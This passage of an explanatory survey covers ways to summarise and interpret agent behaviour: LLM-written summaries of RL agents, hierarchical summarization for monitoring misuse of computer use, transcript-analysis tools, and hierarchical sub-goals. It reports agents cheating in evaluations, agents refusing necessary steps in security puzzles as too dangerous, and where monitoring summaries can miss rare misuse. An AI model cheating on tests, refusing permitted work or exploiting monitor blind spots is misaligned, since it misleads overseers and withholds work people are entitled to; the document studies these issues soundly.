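Admoni and colleagues tested SySLLM on seven agents in five environments from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid tasks that includes Unlock, and on two agents in Crafter. They used gpt-4-turbo, an old model by 2026. A newer one might make fewer mistakes, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the method could work now.

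Six graduate students in reinforcement learning evaluated the summaries of eight of the agents, with three students per agent. Each student watched a two-minute video of the agent and wrote their own summary from similar instructions. Recall is the share of a student's points that also appear in SySLLM's summary. Precision is the share of SySLLM's points that the students accepted. A partial match counts as half.

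| Agent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock, wide view | 0.687 | 0.864 |
| Unlock, short-sighted | 0.878 | 0.839 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Lava Gap | 0.794 | 0.811 |
| Red-Blue Doors | 0.871 | 0.834 |
| Crossing | 0.914 | 0.795 |
| Crafter, resource collector | 0.931 | 0.871 |
| Crafter, random | 0.902 | 0.929 |
| Mean | 0.840 | 0.839 |

The paper describes recall and precision as "consistently above 0.8", but three recall scores and two precision scores are lower. The Crafter agents raise the averages. For the MiniGrid agents alone, mean recall is 0.814 and mean precision is 0.819. The experts also differed a lot. The summary of the wide-view agent covered 50% of one expert's points and 92% of another's.

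Admoni and colleagues used the recursion in Crafter, which has the two highest precision scores. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that recursion is harmless, because they didn't summarise the same buffer with and without it. Each Crafter summary also covered only five episodes.

Another weakness of precision is that people can easily agree with a vague or generally plausible statement. The experts judged whether they agreed with the points that SySLLM had made and they had not. The highest precision score in the table belongs to the random agent in Crafter, whose summary includes the heading "Predictable Behavior". The agent's results may have been predictably poor, but its next move was unpredictable because it chose every action at random. The resource collector's summary has the same heading, so the heading doesn't distinguish the two agents.

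The videos were also too short to check claims about all 50 episodes. If an agent fails in a rare situation that the video and the summary both omit, neither score changes. Still, all the experts rejected one claim, that the Crossing agent frequently checks for walls in its path and in adjacent cells.

Admoni and colleagues also compare the summaries with performance figures, but this tests the claims only loosely. They cite the wide-view agent's 93% success rate as support for the statement that it turns towards the nearest key or door, but an agent that searched along the walls might succeed just as often. A direct test would be to count how often the agent turns left when a key is visible to its left. The buffer already contains the captions needed for this.

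### Preference and performance

The user study covered only Unlock. Its 192 participants watched a two-minute video of one agent, then rated SySLLM's text and a set of highlight clips on eight questions about qualities such as clarity, completeness and accuracy. The text scored better on all eight. When asked directly which summary was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour, 75.5% of participants chose the text. Strength of preference for the text averaged 5.97 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

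In a second task, each participant saw only one kind of summary and had to match it to one of three 20-second videos. They did this once for each of three agents. Participants did better than guessing with both kinds of summary, but the difference between the two kinds wasn't significant for any agent (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). The odds ratios were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so the direction of the difference varied between agents.

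The paper's conclusion that users of the text performed "equally well or better" is too strong. An odds ratio of 0.58 could mean that 84% were right with one kind of summary and 90% with the other, and a study of this size could easily miss such a gap.

Participants' comments suggest why they liked the text so much. One called its information objective and their own interpretation of the clips subjective. Another had seen the agent turn at seemingly random corners and wrote, "The summary explains why." But the language model had only captions of the same kind of behaviour that people can watch, so any reason in the summary was the model's interpretation.

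A ready-made interpretation is easier to use than a set of clips, which can be useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy. But it could also make people trust a false statement. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident in their matches than people who watched the clips (p = 0.0008), but they weren't significantly more accurate. In Solomon and colleagues' study of policy updates, people's satisfaction was also a poor guide to their accuracy.

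The matching task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since a few seconds of video may be enough to tell apart an efficient agent, a short-sighted one and a random one. The summaries might help more than video if people had to predict how an agent would act in a new situation. Until somebody tests this, the 75.5% is evidence that people enjoy reading the summaries more than watching clips, but it doesn't show that they understand the agent any better.

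### Agents whose records are already text

An agent built on a language model doesn't need a captioner, because its record, called a transcript, consists mostly of messages, commands and their results. The difficulty is the transcript's length, which can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, an overview of software for reading transcripts.

The AI company Anthropic used recursive summaries to watch for misuse of "computer use", a feature launched in October 2024 that lets its Claude models operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) explains why checking one interaction at a time isn't enough. A request to click a button may be part of a harmless website test or of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and it may take many requests to tell which.

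The system has two layers. The first summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted and what happened. The second combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report on the types of activity and their possible harms. Unlike SySLLM's layers, these two layers correspond to recognisable units, an interaction and a user's activity. The language model also flags harmful behaviour not listed in its instructions, such as attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

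Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether an interaction was harmful. Sumers and colleagues found the upper layer harder to measure because it contains more abstract inferences. For that layer, a reviewer first read the report. If the reviewer agreed that it pointed to misuse, they then read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others.

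This procedure can expose a false alarm, but it does little to find misuse missing from the report, because a reviewer has no reason to open the interactions behind a harmless-looking report. Even a random sample may miss the misuse. If 3 of a user's 300 interactions are harmful, a sample of 20 has an 81% chance of containing none of them.

### How a false statement reaches the top

Suppose a language model summarises a long transcript in 20 pieces, and one of the summaries contains the false claim that the agent deleted a file. A second-layer summary based only on those 20 may then include the claim that the agent sometimes deletes files, since nothing in its input contradicts the mistake. A third layer might shorten this to "careless with files", which no longer refers to a specific event that anyone could check.

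Even a low error rate can cause this. If each of the 20 pieces has a 5% chance of containing a false statement, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one piece contains a false statement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Errors in the summaries do more damage to claims about rare events than to claims about common behaviour. With Anthropic's accuracy figure, about 12 of 300 summaries would have a serious inaccuracy. Those 12 would hardly affect a conclusion that the user mostly fills in forms, but a conclusion that the user once tried to buy explosives may depend on a single summary, which may be one of the 12.

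Repeated mistakes are more dangerous than independent ones. If the instructions suggest that the agent can't see far, the language model may make the same false statement about every piece. In the layer above, 20 summaries then agree, so the false statement looks well supported. SySLLM runs this risk because it uses the same instructions for every piece and every layer.

Research on summarising other kinds of text offers ways to measure what information is lost. *Agent4cs* (2026), on summarising large collections of code, reports that similarity scores fell by 10% to 20% from the lower to the higher layers with every language model it tested. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) instead measures how well a language model answers questions from the summaries, using separate questions for each level of a document.

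The same test would work for recorded agents. Someone could write questions about the original steps, such as how often the agent dropped its key, and find the layer where the answer disappears or changes. This would catch omissions as well as false statements, whereas a similarity score can stay high even when a summary drops a "not".

### Links back to the source

A statement is easier to check if it links to the steps behind it. Docent, software from the research organisation Transluce, provides such links. In the example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, one language model writes a sentence or two about the mistakes in each of 100 transcripts. Another then reads all 100 summaries together and sorts the mistakes into 5 to 10 categories. Users can inspect the input, instructions and output of every step.

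The example uses a smaller model to read the transcripts than to sort the summaries. This saves money because the transcripts are most of the text, but any mistakes the weaker model makes there affect every layer above.

After finding the most common types of failure, a user can also have Docent return to the transcripts of one type and divide them into more specific failures. The levels of detail then depend on the user's questions rather than on the length of the text. This is more useful to a developer because the aim is to find a failure specific enough to fix.

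Transluce's *Docent Agent* points out that each step can cite only the items it received directly. A report written from summaries can therefore cite those summaries, but not the transcripts behind them. To reach a transcript, a reader has to open the cited summary and follow its links, and each further layer of summaries adds another link to follow. Links also can't lead to anything the summary left out.

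### Dividing a run by what the agent is doing

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) divides transcripts into phases of behaviour. People list the possible activities for a type of task in advance, and a language model labels each part of a transcript with one of them. Neighbouring steps with the same label form a phase, and every label links to the steps it came from.

Pilditch and colleagues use the example of a single run in which an agent tried to write a machine-learning research paper. The run generated about 13 million tokens, and they reduced the main agent's 580 outputs to 129 phases, such as testing a method or drafting the manuscript. They then drew a graph of the transitions between activities, much like a policy graph. It showed one loop of building and testing and another of writing and reviewing.

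Only 2 of the 580 outputs received the label "Hypothesising". The agent may have had few new ideas, but each output could have only one label, so an idea that came up during other work might not have been labelled. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as only weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

The labels also describe only part of the work. The main agent delegated tasks to other agents, which generated 89% of the tokens. Transect labels these agents by what the main agent asked them to do, which may differ from what they did.

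To see how stable the labels were, the researchers had the same language model, Claude Opus 4.7, label every output five times. All five labels agreed for about 82% of the outputs. The researchers stress that this doesn't show the labels are correct, since the model could make the same mistake five times. Checking correctness would require labels from human experts, which they didn't collect.

Transect can also have a model review uncertain labels and a random sample of the others. By default, this is the same model that assigned the labels, so it may repeat its mistakes. If there are several attempts at a task and the user doesn't choose one, Transect analyses the earliest successful attempt. Someone looking for dangerous behaviour would need to change this default, because the failures may be more informative.

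People still have to read some of the original transcripts. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it used AI tools to find cases of agents cheating in its tests. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written with researchers from CAISI and other organisations, recommends reading some transcripts in full before automating anything. It suggests choosing some at random and others deliberately, such as runs that succeeded suspiciously quickly, and including extra examples of rare but important situations.

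Their worked example concerns agents that did unexpectedly badly on a set of computer-security puzzles. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that agents had sometimes refused a necessary step because they considered it too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few of these refusals but missed others that were worded differently. A summary that recorded only the agent's failure would have been accurate but would have left the impression that the agent lacked the skill.

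## Hierarchical agents whose sub-goals serve as explanations

Transect has to work out afterwards which activity each part of a transcript belongs to. A hierarchical agent avoids some of this guesswork because one part chooses a sub-goal before another part acts, and a program can record the choice. Saulières lists 20 works on hierarchical policies, 12 of which focus on interpretability. Three of those 12 show how such a record can help, though only in small simulated worlds.

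### How a two-level agent runs

The upper policy picks a sub-goal g based on the state. The lower policy, π(a | s, g), then picks individual actions based on both the state and the sub-goal. When the agent reaches the sub-goal or stops pursuing it, for example because a time limit runs out, the upper policy picks again.

The upper policy learns from the reward for the whole task, while the lower policy gets its own reward for approaching the sub-goal. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) gives a common form:

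r = −‖φ(s′) − g‖²

Here φ(s′) is a short description of the next state, such as the agent's position. The reward is −1 if a step leaves the agent one metre from the sub-goal and −9 if it leaves the agent three metres away.

In the two-room grid from the section on important moments, the upper policy might choose "key", "door" and "goal" in turn, while the lower policy makes the ten moves. Just after the agent picks up the key, the record might read "door, down", which shows both what the agent is trying to do and how. A highlight clip of the same moment would show only a move down. Someone who knows the sub-goal can also predict roughly the next four moves.

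### Skills with names

In *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained an agent to handle coloured blocks in Minecraft. Each of the 24 tasks is a two-word instruction that combines a skill (find, get, put or stack) with one of six colours. People add the skills in stages, and each stage puts a new policy on top of the earlier ones, so the finished agent has more than two levels.

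At each decision, a "switch policy" chooses whether to take a single action, such as "turn left", or to use the policy from the previous stage. If it chooses the earlier policy, an "instruction policy" picks a two-word instruction for that policy, which then runs until it finishes before the next decision. For "stack blue", the resulting plan is "get blue", "find blue", "put blue".

Some sequences make no sense, such as putting down a block before picking one up. The agent learns the usual order from its successful episodes by counting how often each choice follows another in the same task. Shu and colleagues call these statistics a stochastic temporal grammar, although they form a simple Markov chain. The agent multiplies the statistics by the instruction policy's probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1.

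Suppose the agent is stacking blue blocks and has just completed "get blue". The instruction policy gives "find blue" a probability of 0.4 and "put blue" 0.6, but in past successes the next instruction was "find blue" 80% of the time and "put blue" 10%. Multiplying the policy's probabilities by these frequencies gives 0.32 for "find blue" and 0.06 for "put blue", so "find blue" becomes about five times as likely as "put blue".

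One could draw the grammar as a policy graph whose nodes have names from the start. The graph would show how the agent behaves when it succeeds, because it leaves out failed episodes. *Semantic RL with Action Grammars* (2019) instead infers its grammar from sequences of single actions, so nobody has to define the skills. But its multi-step units have names like "B", and a person has to examine the moves in B to find out what it does.

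Shu and colleagues compared their agent with a flat policy, which maps the state and the instruction directly to an action. They trained both in a small room and then removed a wall to enlarge the room.

| Task | Hierarchical, small room | Flat, small room | Hierarchical, big room | Flat, big room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 99.5% | 98.0% | 72.3% | 51.5% |
| Get | 97.0% | 96.5% | 64.8% | 45.0% |
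| Put | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stack | 95.5% | – | 61.3% | – |

The flat policy has no result for stacking because it had not learned the full set of tasks after four days of training. The hierarchical agent did better in the big room mainly because it could repeat an instruction, such as "find blue", until it worked.

The evidence that people can understand the agent is weaker. Shu and colleagues show some typical plans, which adapt to the situation. One leaves out the "find" instruction because the agent is already standing in front of the block, and another repeats it because the first attempt fell short. But the researchers didn't ask anyone to predict the agent's behaviour from these plans. The plans also have gaps wherever the agent acts without an instruction. In one example of "get blue", the agent finds the block and then turns left, and the plan doesn't explain why.

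### Sentences as sub-goals

*Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) uses whole sentences as sub-goals, which can describe how several objects should be arranged in a way that two words can't. The agent pushes objects in a simulation to complete tasks such as ordering them by colour, and gets a reward only when the whole arrangement is correct. The upper policy picks one of 80 sentences, or 240 in a more varied version, and the lower policy has five steps to make it true.

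The lower policy earns a reward when its action makes the sentence true. This rarely happens early in training, so the researchers relabel failed attempts. If the agent was told to put a red ball in front of a blue cube but moved a green ball behind the cube, the attempt becomes a successful example of "green ball behind blue cube".

A sentence like this is true of many arrangements, so it picks out the feature that matters and omits the rest, as a good abstract state does. But these sentences can overlap, as the intentions in Overcooked did.

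Jiang and colleagues checked whether the lower policy could follow unfamiliar instructions by training it on some sentences and testing it on others. In the harder test, "red" appeared in the first half of every test sentence but never in the first half of a training sentence. They compared ordinary language with a code that carried the same information but didn't preserve the sentence's structure. The table shows the average number of instructions completed in 100 steps.

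| Form of the instructions | Random choice of test sentences | Test sentences with "red" in the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 21.49 | 8.13 |
| Code without sentence structure | 5.78 | 0.76 |
| Random baseline | 0.21 | 0.18 |

With language, the agent completed a new instruction about every 4.7 steps in the easier test, close to the five steps that the upper policy allows. In the harder test it needed about 12.3 steps. If the upper policy used an instruction like those in the harder test, the instruction could describe the agent's aim correctly, but a reader would often not see the result within five steps.

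The complete agent solved all three basic tasks. An ordinary, non-hierarchical agent solved two, and two hierarchical methods without language, Option-Critic and HIRO, did not learn a reasonable policy for any of them. This comparison favours the language agent, because during training it had access to a program that determined which sentences were true. The comparison with the code is fairer, since both versions had access to this program.

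Jiang and colleagues describe the upper policy as interpretable because its choices are sentences. That seems reasonable for a single choice, but it is less clear that someone could work out the planned arrangement from a series of sentences that each describe a few objects. The experiments did not test this, as they measured only the agent's performance.

### Explaining an action in the light of the current goal

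A sub-goal doesn't explain why the agent chose one way of reaching it over another. *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations* (Rietz, Magg and colleagues, 2022) combines sub-goals with a method for explaining single actions.

Reward decomposition splits the reward into parts with separate meanings, such as one for making progress and one for staying clear of an obstacle. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each part and takes the action with the highest total:

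Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Each part has to learn what will happen if the whole agent chooses the next action a⁺:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α[r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate. If each part were instead updated using its own highest-valued action, the progress part might estimate the value of driving straight past the obstacle, while the obstacle part estimated the value of staying away from it. The total would then combine the values of two incompatible behaviours.

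To explain why the agent preferred one action to another, one subtracts their Q-values part by part. For example, if driving east is worth −50 for progress and −12 for the obstacle, and driving south is worth −54 and −3, the totals are −62 and −57, so the agent drives south. Driving south is 4 points worse for progress but 9 points better for the obstacle.

Rietz and colleagues tested this in a simulated 12-by-12-metre arena with an obstacle on the left side. The agent has to visit one location on the left and one on the right, in either order. The researchers first placed a non-hierarchical agent in the centre. Its values slightly favoured driving east, and the obstacle barely affected them. This could mean that the agent would go all the way to the right, where the obstacle doesn't matter, or that it would soon turn back to the left. When they changed the state to show that the agent had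 already visited the right-hand location, the obstacle affected the values noticeably more.

The hierarchical version resolves this ambiguity. Its upper policy picks one of 121 points in the arena, and the lower policy drives towards it. The agent drove south to avoid the penalty for getting too close to the obstacle when the sub-goal was on the far side of it, and east when the sub-goal was on the other side. The obstacle part of the value of driving east was ten times as large in the first case as in the second, although the step leads to the same place in both. The values differ because they include everything the agent expects to do after that step.

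This shows why explaining an action requires a goal, but each sub-goal covers only a short distance. The agent moves 25 centimetres per step and has ten steps to reach each sub-goal, so it can travel at most 2.5 metres before the upper policy chooses again. Someone who sees a sub-goal two metres to the east still can't be sure which of the two locations the agent will visit first.

Rietz and colleagues also found that the values kept changing long after the agent was succeeding almost 100% of the time. The same action could therefore get a different explanation depending on when training stopped. A small obstacle value is also ambiguous, because the agent may have learned to avoid the obstacle perfectly or may not have learned that the obstacle carries a penalty. The researchers designed the sub-goals and the parts of the reward by hand. They say the most important next step is a user study.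 *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) applies reward decomposition to robots, using larger, task-specific actions so that the explanations don't concern individual movements.

### Options that mean nothing

In all three cases, people chose what a sub-goal could be. When an agent learns its own options, they may not correspond to anything a person would recognise, which is the main objection to using sub-goals as explanations. The usual example is Option-Critic, which Pierre-Luc Bacon and colleagues introduced in 2017. It learns the options, the rule for ending them and the policy for choosing among them from the task's reward.

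These options can shrink to a single action, or one option can take over the whole task and never end, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) and *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) both report. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an agent often learns several options that behave almost identically. If the option changes at every step, knowing the current one tells a reader little about what comes next. If it never changes, the reader learns only that the agent is doing the task. If two options behave alike, a switch between them wrongly suggests that the agent's behavior has changed.

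Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, explain why Option-Critic's options tend to become short. The algorithm adjusts the chance of ending an option o according to

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − maxₒ′ Q(s, o′)

A is the value of the current option minus the value of the best one. If the current option is worth 5.0 and the best is worth 5.1, A is −0.1, and the algorithm makes the current option more likely to end. If the current option is the best, A is 0 and its chance of ending doesn't change. A can never be positive, so the algorithm never makes an option less likely to end.

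Liu and Jing then tested whether Option-Critic benefits from options that last several steps. They trained one version normally and forced another to end its option after every step. The table shows the expected number of steps to the goal in Four Rooms, with a limit of 1,000 steps.

| Number of options | Learned rule for ending | Forced to end every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
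| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

More options helped a lot, but the two versions differed by no more than chance could explain. The benefit of extra options therefore doesn't depend on their lasting several steps. With the original reward, which the agent receives only at the goal, the learned rule helped with two options but hurt with eight.

The extra options acted as backups. In the standard version of the algorithm, an option settles on an action quickly. If four actions are equally likely and one seems better by only 0.008, a single update raises that action's probability above 70%. The option then rarely tries anything else, so an early mistake can become permanent. Liu and Jing found that a typical option had settled on a wrong action in about 60% of states, however many options there were. But as they added options, the chance that every option was wrong in the same state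 fell from 59% to 4%.

The researchers could repair this without adding options. With the original reward, an agent with one option needed 306.7 steps on average. When they made it choose 10% of its actions at random during the second half of training, the average fell to 55.4, about the same as the 56.4 steps that an agent with eight options needed without the added random actions.

When the eight-option agent switches from option 3 to option 5, it is probably because option 5 happened to have a usable action in that cell, though an observer might think the agent had finished crossing a room. These detailed results show that an agent can perform much better with more options without the options becoming any more meaningful. They come from one algorithm in one small grid, so they may not hold for all learned options.

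### What readable sub-goals cost

One response is to penalize the agent for switching. With a penalty of 0.2, the agent in the earlier example would keep the option worth 5.0, because the better option is worth only 0.1 more. Options then last longer, but here the agent gives up 0.1 in value. The right penalty is also hard to find, because the agent still switches all the time if it is too small and never switches if it is too large. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would require a penalty ten times as large. Even a well-chosen penalty affects only how long an option lasts.

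*Attention Option-Critic* has each option attend to its own selection of features, and reports that this makes the options easier to interpret. These features show what an option depends on but may not reveal its purpose, since an option that relies on the agent's position could be taking the agent anywhere.

Sub-goals expressed in language have a meaning from the start, but they take more preparation. Jiang and colleagues needed a set of sentences suited to their simulation and a way to check which ones were true. They suggest that image-captioning and question-answering models could eventually check the sentences for real robots. Errors in those models would affect what the agent learns to do when it receives a sentence.

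A third option is to have a symbolic planner choose the sub-goals. *Generative World Models of Tasks* (Hill, 2025) describes one such method, HS-MARL, for simulated robot soccer. The planner might divide "score a goal" into getting the ball, moving to a shooting position and taking the shot, and learned policies then carry out each part. A person can read the plan directly, and Hill reports that the planner improved performance and made learning faster. But somebody has to describe the game to the planner in a formal language, and that description limits the plan just as SySLLM's captions limit its summaries. Hill proposes that large language models could generate such task structures.

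Fixed skills can also limit what an agent can do. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door-opening skill that fails when a door is stuck and needs an unusual push. Shu and colleagues' agent can avoid this problem because it can always take single actions without an instruction. But its plans don't explain those actions, so this flexibility leaves its explanations incomplete.

### Does the sub-goal control the behaviour?

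A readable sub-goal can still mislead if the lower policy's actions don't depend on it. Suppose the upper policy in the two-room grid always chooses "key" when the agent doesn't have the key. The lower policy could then learn to fetch the key whenever the agent doesn't have it, without using the sub-goal. "Key" would correctly describe what the agent does in every normal run. But if a supervisor changed the sub-goal to "bottom right corner", the agent would still fetch the key.

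One can test for this by changing the sub-goal while keeping everything else the same:

1. Stop training, so that neither policy changes during the test.
2. Put the agent in a recorded state and replace its sub-goal with another that it could reach from there.
3. Let the lower policy act, and record whether the agent reaches the new sub-goal, the old one or neither.
4. Repeat this from many states, and also with no sub-goal at all.

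If the agent goes to the old sub-goal, it is probably ignoring the new one. If it reaches neither, it may be responding to the new one but lack the skill to reach it. Removing whatever attracts the agent to the old sub-goal, such as the key, helps distinguish these explanations.

Rietz and colleagues' comparison is a small test of this kind. Only the sub-goal differed between the two states, and the agent drove south in one and east in the other. They caution that the lower policy's other inputs, such as which locations the agent has already visited, could also affect its actions. The lower policy may have learned to rely on its sub-goal because the researchers first trained it with random ones, which it couldn't infer from the state. Jiang and colleagues also trained their lower policy separately, on a wide range of instructions. It completed 21.49 instructions, against 0.21 for the random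 baseline, which would be hard to explain if its actions didn't depend on them.

Shu and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They trained an agent to get a block when no other blocks were present, then tested it in a room with several. The hierarchical agent succeeded 94% of the time and the flat policy 29%. The hierarchical agent must usually have gone to the block named in its task, and it probably did so by passing the right colour to its "find" skill. Replacing the instruction mid-run would have tested this directly, but the researchers did not do so.

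### Robots that ignore their instructions

Researchers have run larger tests on vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. These models have only one level, so the evidence is indirect. But the instruction has the same function as a sub-goal, since it is supposed to determine what the robot does in a given scene.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) tested three such models on simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects. It first removed the instructions from familiar tasks, then paired the familiar scenes with new instructions that could be carried out there.

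| Model | Familiar task, with instruction | Familiar task, no instruction | New instruction: completes new task | New instruction: completes old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π₀.₅ | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

All three models completed the old task far more often than the new one. Their success rates of over 90% on familiar tasks did not reveal this, because on those tasks the instruction and the habit led to the same behaviour. Similarly, a sub-goal can predict an agent's behaviour well in normal runs without controlling it.

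π₀ also shows why it isn't enough to remove the instruction. It usually failed without one, which suggests that it depends on language. Yet with a new instruction, it still carried out the old task 45% of the time. It seems to need some instruction before it can act properly, but not necessarily the right one.

Fang and colleagues then removed the object that the robot had learned to handle in each scene. Average success with the new instructions rose from 20% to 40% on the tasks used for this test. Habit was therefore part of the problem, but the models still failed most of the time, so they must also have lacked some of the necessary skill.

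*LangForce* (2026) reports a similar result from a different simulated benchmark. A model trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. The paper calls this an "illusion of instruction following". If the scene already shows which task comes next, training does little to teach a model to follow the instructions.

One remedy makes the instruction count for more while the robot is running. Fang and colleagues compute the robot's movement with and without the instruction and exaggerate the difference:

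a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

If the arm would move 10 cm to the left without the instruction and 8 cm with it, setting ω to 3 gives 10 + 3 × (8 − 10) = 4 cm. When a separately trained model predicted the movement without instructions, this raised π₀.₅'s success on new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7% and lowered the rate at which it completed the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. The robot still did the old task more often than the one it was instructed to do.

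*CAST* (2025) instead adds training examples in which similar scenes come with different instructions and actions, so the model can't choose the right action from the scene alone. The equivalent for a hierarchical agent would be to train the lower policy on many sub-goals from the same state.

### Sub-goals that the agent doesn't reach

A sub-goal can control the lower policy and still be a poor description of where the agent is going. Suppose the lower policy always stops a metre short of its sub-goal. The upper policy could learn to set sub-goals a metre beyond where the agent has to go. Changing the sub-goal would still change the behaviour, so the agent would pass the test, but a reader who took each sub-goal as the agent's destination would be wrong by a metre.

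*Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) points out that conventional hierarchical agents don't have to reach the sub-goal exactly, and that the upper policy may keep choosing sub-goals that don't work. It therefore gives the upper policy credit only when the lower policy reaches the assigned sub-goal. Rietz and colleagues similarly gave their upper policy a reward of −4 for a sub-goal that the agent reached and −10 for one that it missed.

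A supervisor can check for this problem without interfering with the agent by comparing each recorded sub-goal with where the agent was when the upper policy chose the next one. If the agent regularly ends up somewhere else, the actual end points are a better guide to what it will do than the sub-goals.

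## Adding any number of levels, and the errors that build up

A hierarchical agent can have any number of levels, because another policy can always choose among the policies that set the sub-goals. An observer without the agent's records would have to work out from its movements which policy is running at each level. Bui, Venkatesh and West (2002), in *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model*, show how to do this for a hierarchy of any depth. They wanted to recognise what people were doing from camera footage, but the same calculation would work on the recorded trajectory of a trained agent.

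### Inferring the policy at each level

In their model, level 0 consists of single actions. A level-1 policy chooses actions, a level-2 policy chooses level-1 policies, and so on. Each policy has the same three parts as an option. A policy can stop only when the policy it chose has also stopped.

The simulated example is a building with eight rooms in two wings. The level-1 policies leave a room by a particular door, the level-2 policies leave a wing by a particular exit, and the level-3 policies leave the building. Two people in the same cell may be heading for different doors, so the current position alone doesn't determine the probabilities of the next move. With two or more levels of policies, the sequence of positions is therefore generally not Markov, even though each policy depends only on the current position, so the model tracks the running policies as well as the position.

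A small example shows how the inference works. A person in a room with two doors will leave the building by the north or the south exit, and both are equally likely beforehand. People heading north choose door 1 80% of the time, and people heading south choose it 30% of the time. Someone walking to door 1 steps left with probability 0.9, and someone walking to door 2 steps left with probability 0.2. The observer sees one step to the left and multiplies the probabilities for each combination:

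- north exit, door 1: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36
- north exit, door 2: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02
- south exit, door 1: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.135
- south exit, door 2: 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.07

Dividing by the total of 0.585 gives the new probabilities. Each further step to the left multiplies the combinations by 0.9 or 0.2 again, as long as the person is still walking to the same door.

| Steps to the left | Heading for door 1 | Leaving by the north exit |
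|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 50% |
| 1 | 85% | 65% |
| 2 | 96% | 71% |
| Many | Almost 100% | 73% |

The observer soon knows which door the person has chosen but remains unsure about the exit. The steps are evidence about the exit only because they show which door was chosen, so once the door is clear, more steps toward it add no information about the exit. To learn more about the exit, the observer has to wait until the person chooses another door.

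Bui and colleagues prove a general version of this. If we know which policy is running at one level, and when and where it began, the levels above it are independent of the levels below it. The probabilities therefore form a chain in which each level connects only to its neighbours. Without this result, the observer would have to consider every combination of policies. With four policies at each level, there are 64 combinations for three levels and more than a million for ten.

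The chain is exact only if the observer knows every position and when each policy stopped. Cameras don't provide this, so the method makes many random guesses at the positions and stopping times, does the exact calculation for each guess, and gives more weight to guesses that fit the footage. Extra levels don't make the guessing harder, because the method never guesses the policies. In the simulated building, the method was about eight times as efficient as one that did guess the policies, on a measure that combines error and computing time.

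The researchers also ran the system on six cameras covering a corridor, a laboratory and two offices. When one person stopped at a computer, the system first gave equal probabilities to using it and to walking past, then settled on "using" after the person had stayed for a while. While the person was in the laboratory, the estimate of which exit they would take hardly changed, for the same reason as in the example. These are illustrations from two people's walks, and the paper reports no accuracy rate over many people. Both the simulation and the camera system had three levels, so the claim about greater depth depends on the analysis.

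### The hierarchy has to come first

The researchers wrote the whole hierarchy themselves, dividing the space into regions, grouping the regions into larger ones, and listing the policies for each. In the simulation, they also chose the policies' probabilities by hand and gave the observer the same numbers that produced the movements. They suggest estimating these probabilities from recorded runs in future work, but somebody would still need to list the policies.

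A missing policy can cause a confident mistake, because the probabilities at each level always add up to 1. The policies listed for the laboratory included "walk-around", which the system correctly recognised in the second person's path. If nobody had listed it, the system would have divided the probability among the other policies, such as walking to the printer. When every listed policy makes the observed path unlikely, a policy may be missing, but the final percentages don't show this.

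For an agent without a hierarchy, the model would return an answer at each level whether or not the levels describe anything real. Comparing the predicted next moves with the agent's actual moves would be a better test than the model's confidence.

### Building the layers from the bottom

Another approach is to build the levels into the agent. *Multi-layer Abstraction for Nested Generation of Options (MANGO) in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Arcudi, Sartor and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent one layer at a time on a version of Frozen Lake. The agent crosses a 16 × 16 grid to reach a gift, and the episode ends if it falls into a hole.

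At level i, each abstract state is a block of 2ⁱ × 2ⁱ cells. Level 1 has blocks of four cells, level 2 has blocks of sixteen, and each larger block consists of whole smaller ones. Every level has the same four moves, up, down, left and right, each of which should take the agent to the next block in that direction. A level-2 move is an option with a policy over level-1 moves, each of which has a policy over single steps. From the left edge of a block without holes, a level-2 move to the right takes two level-1 moves, or four steps.

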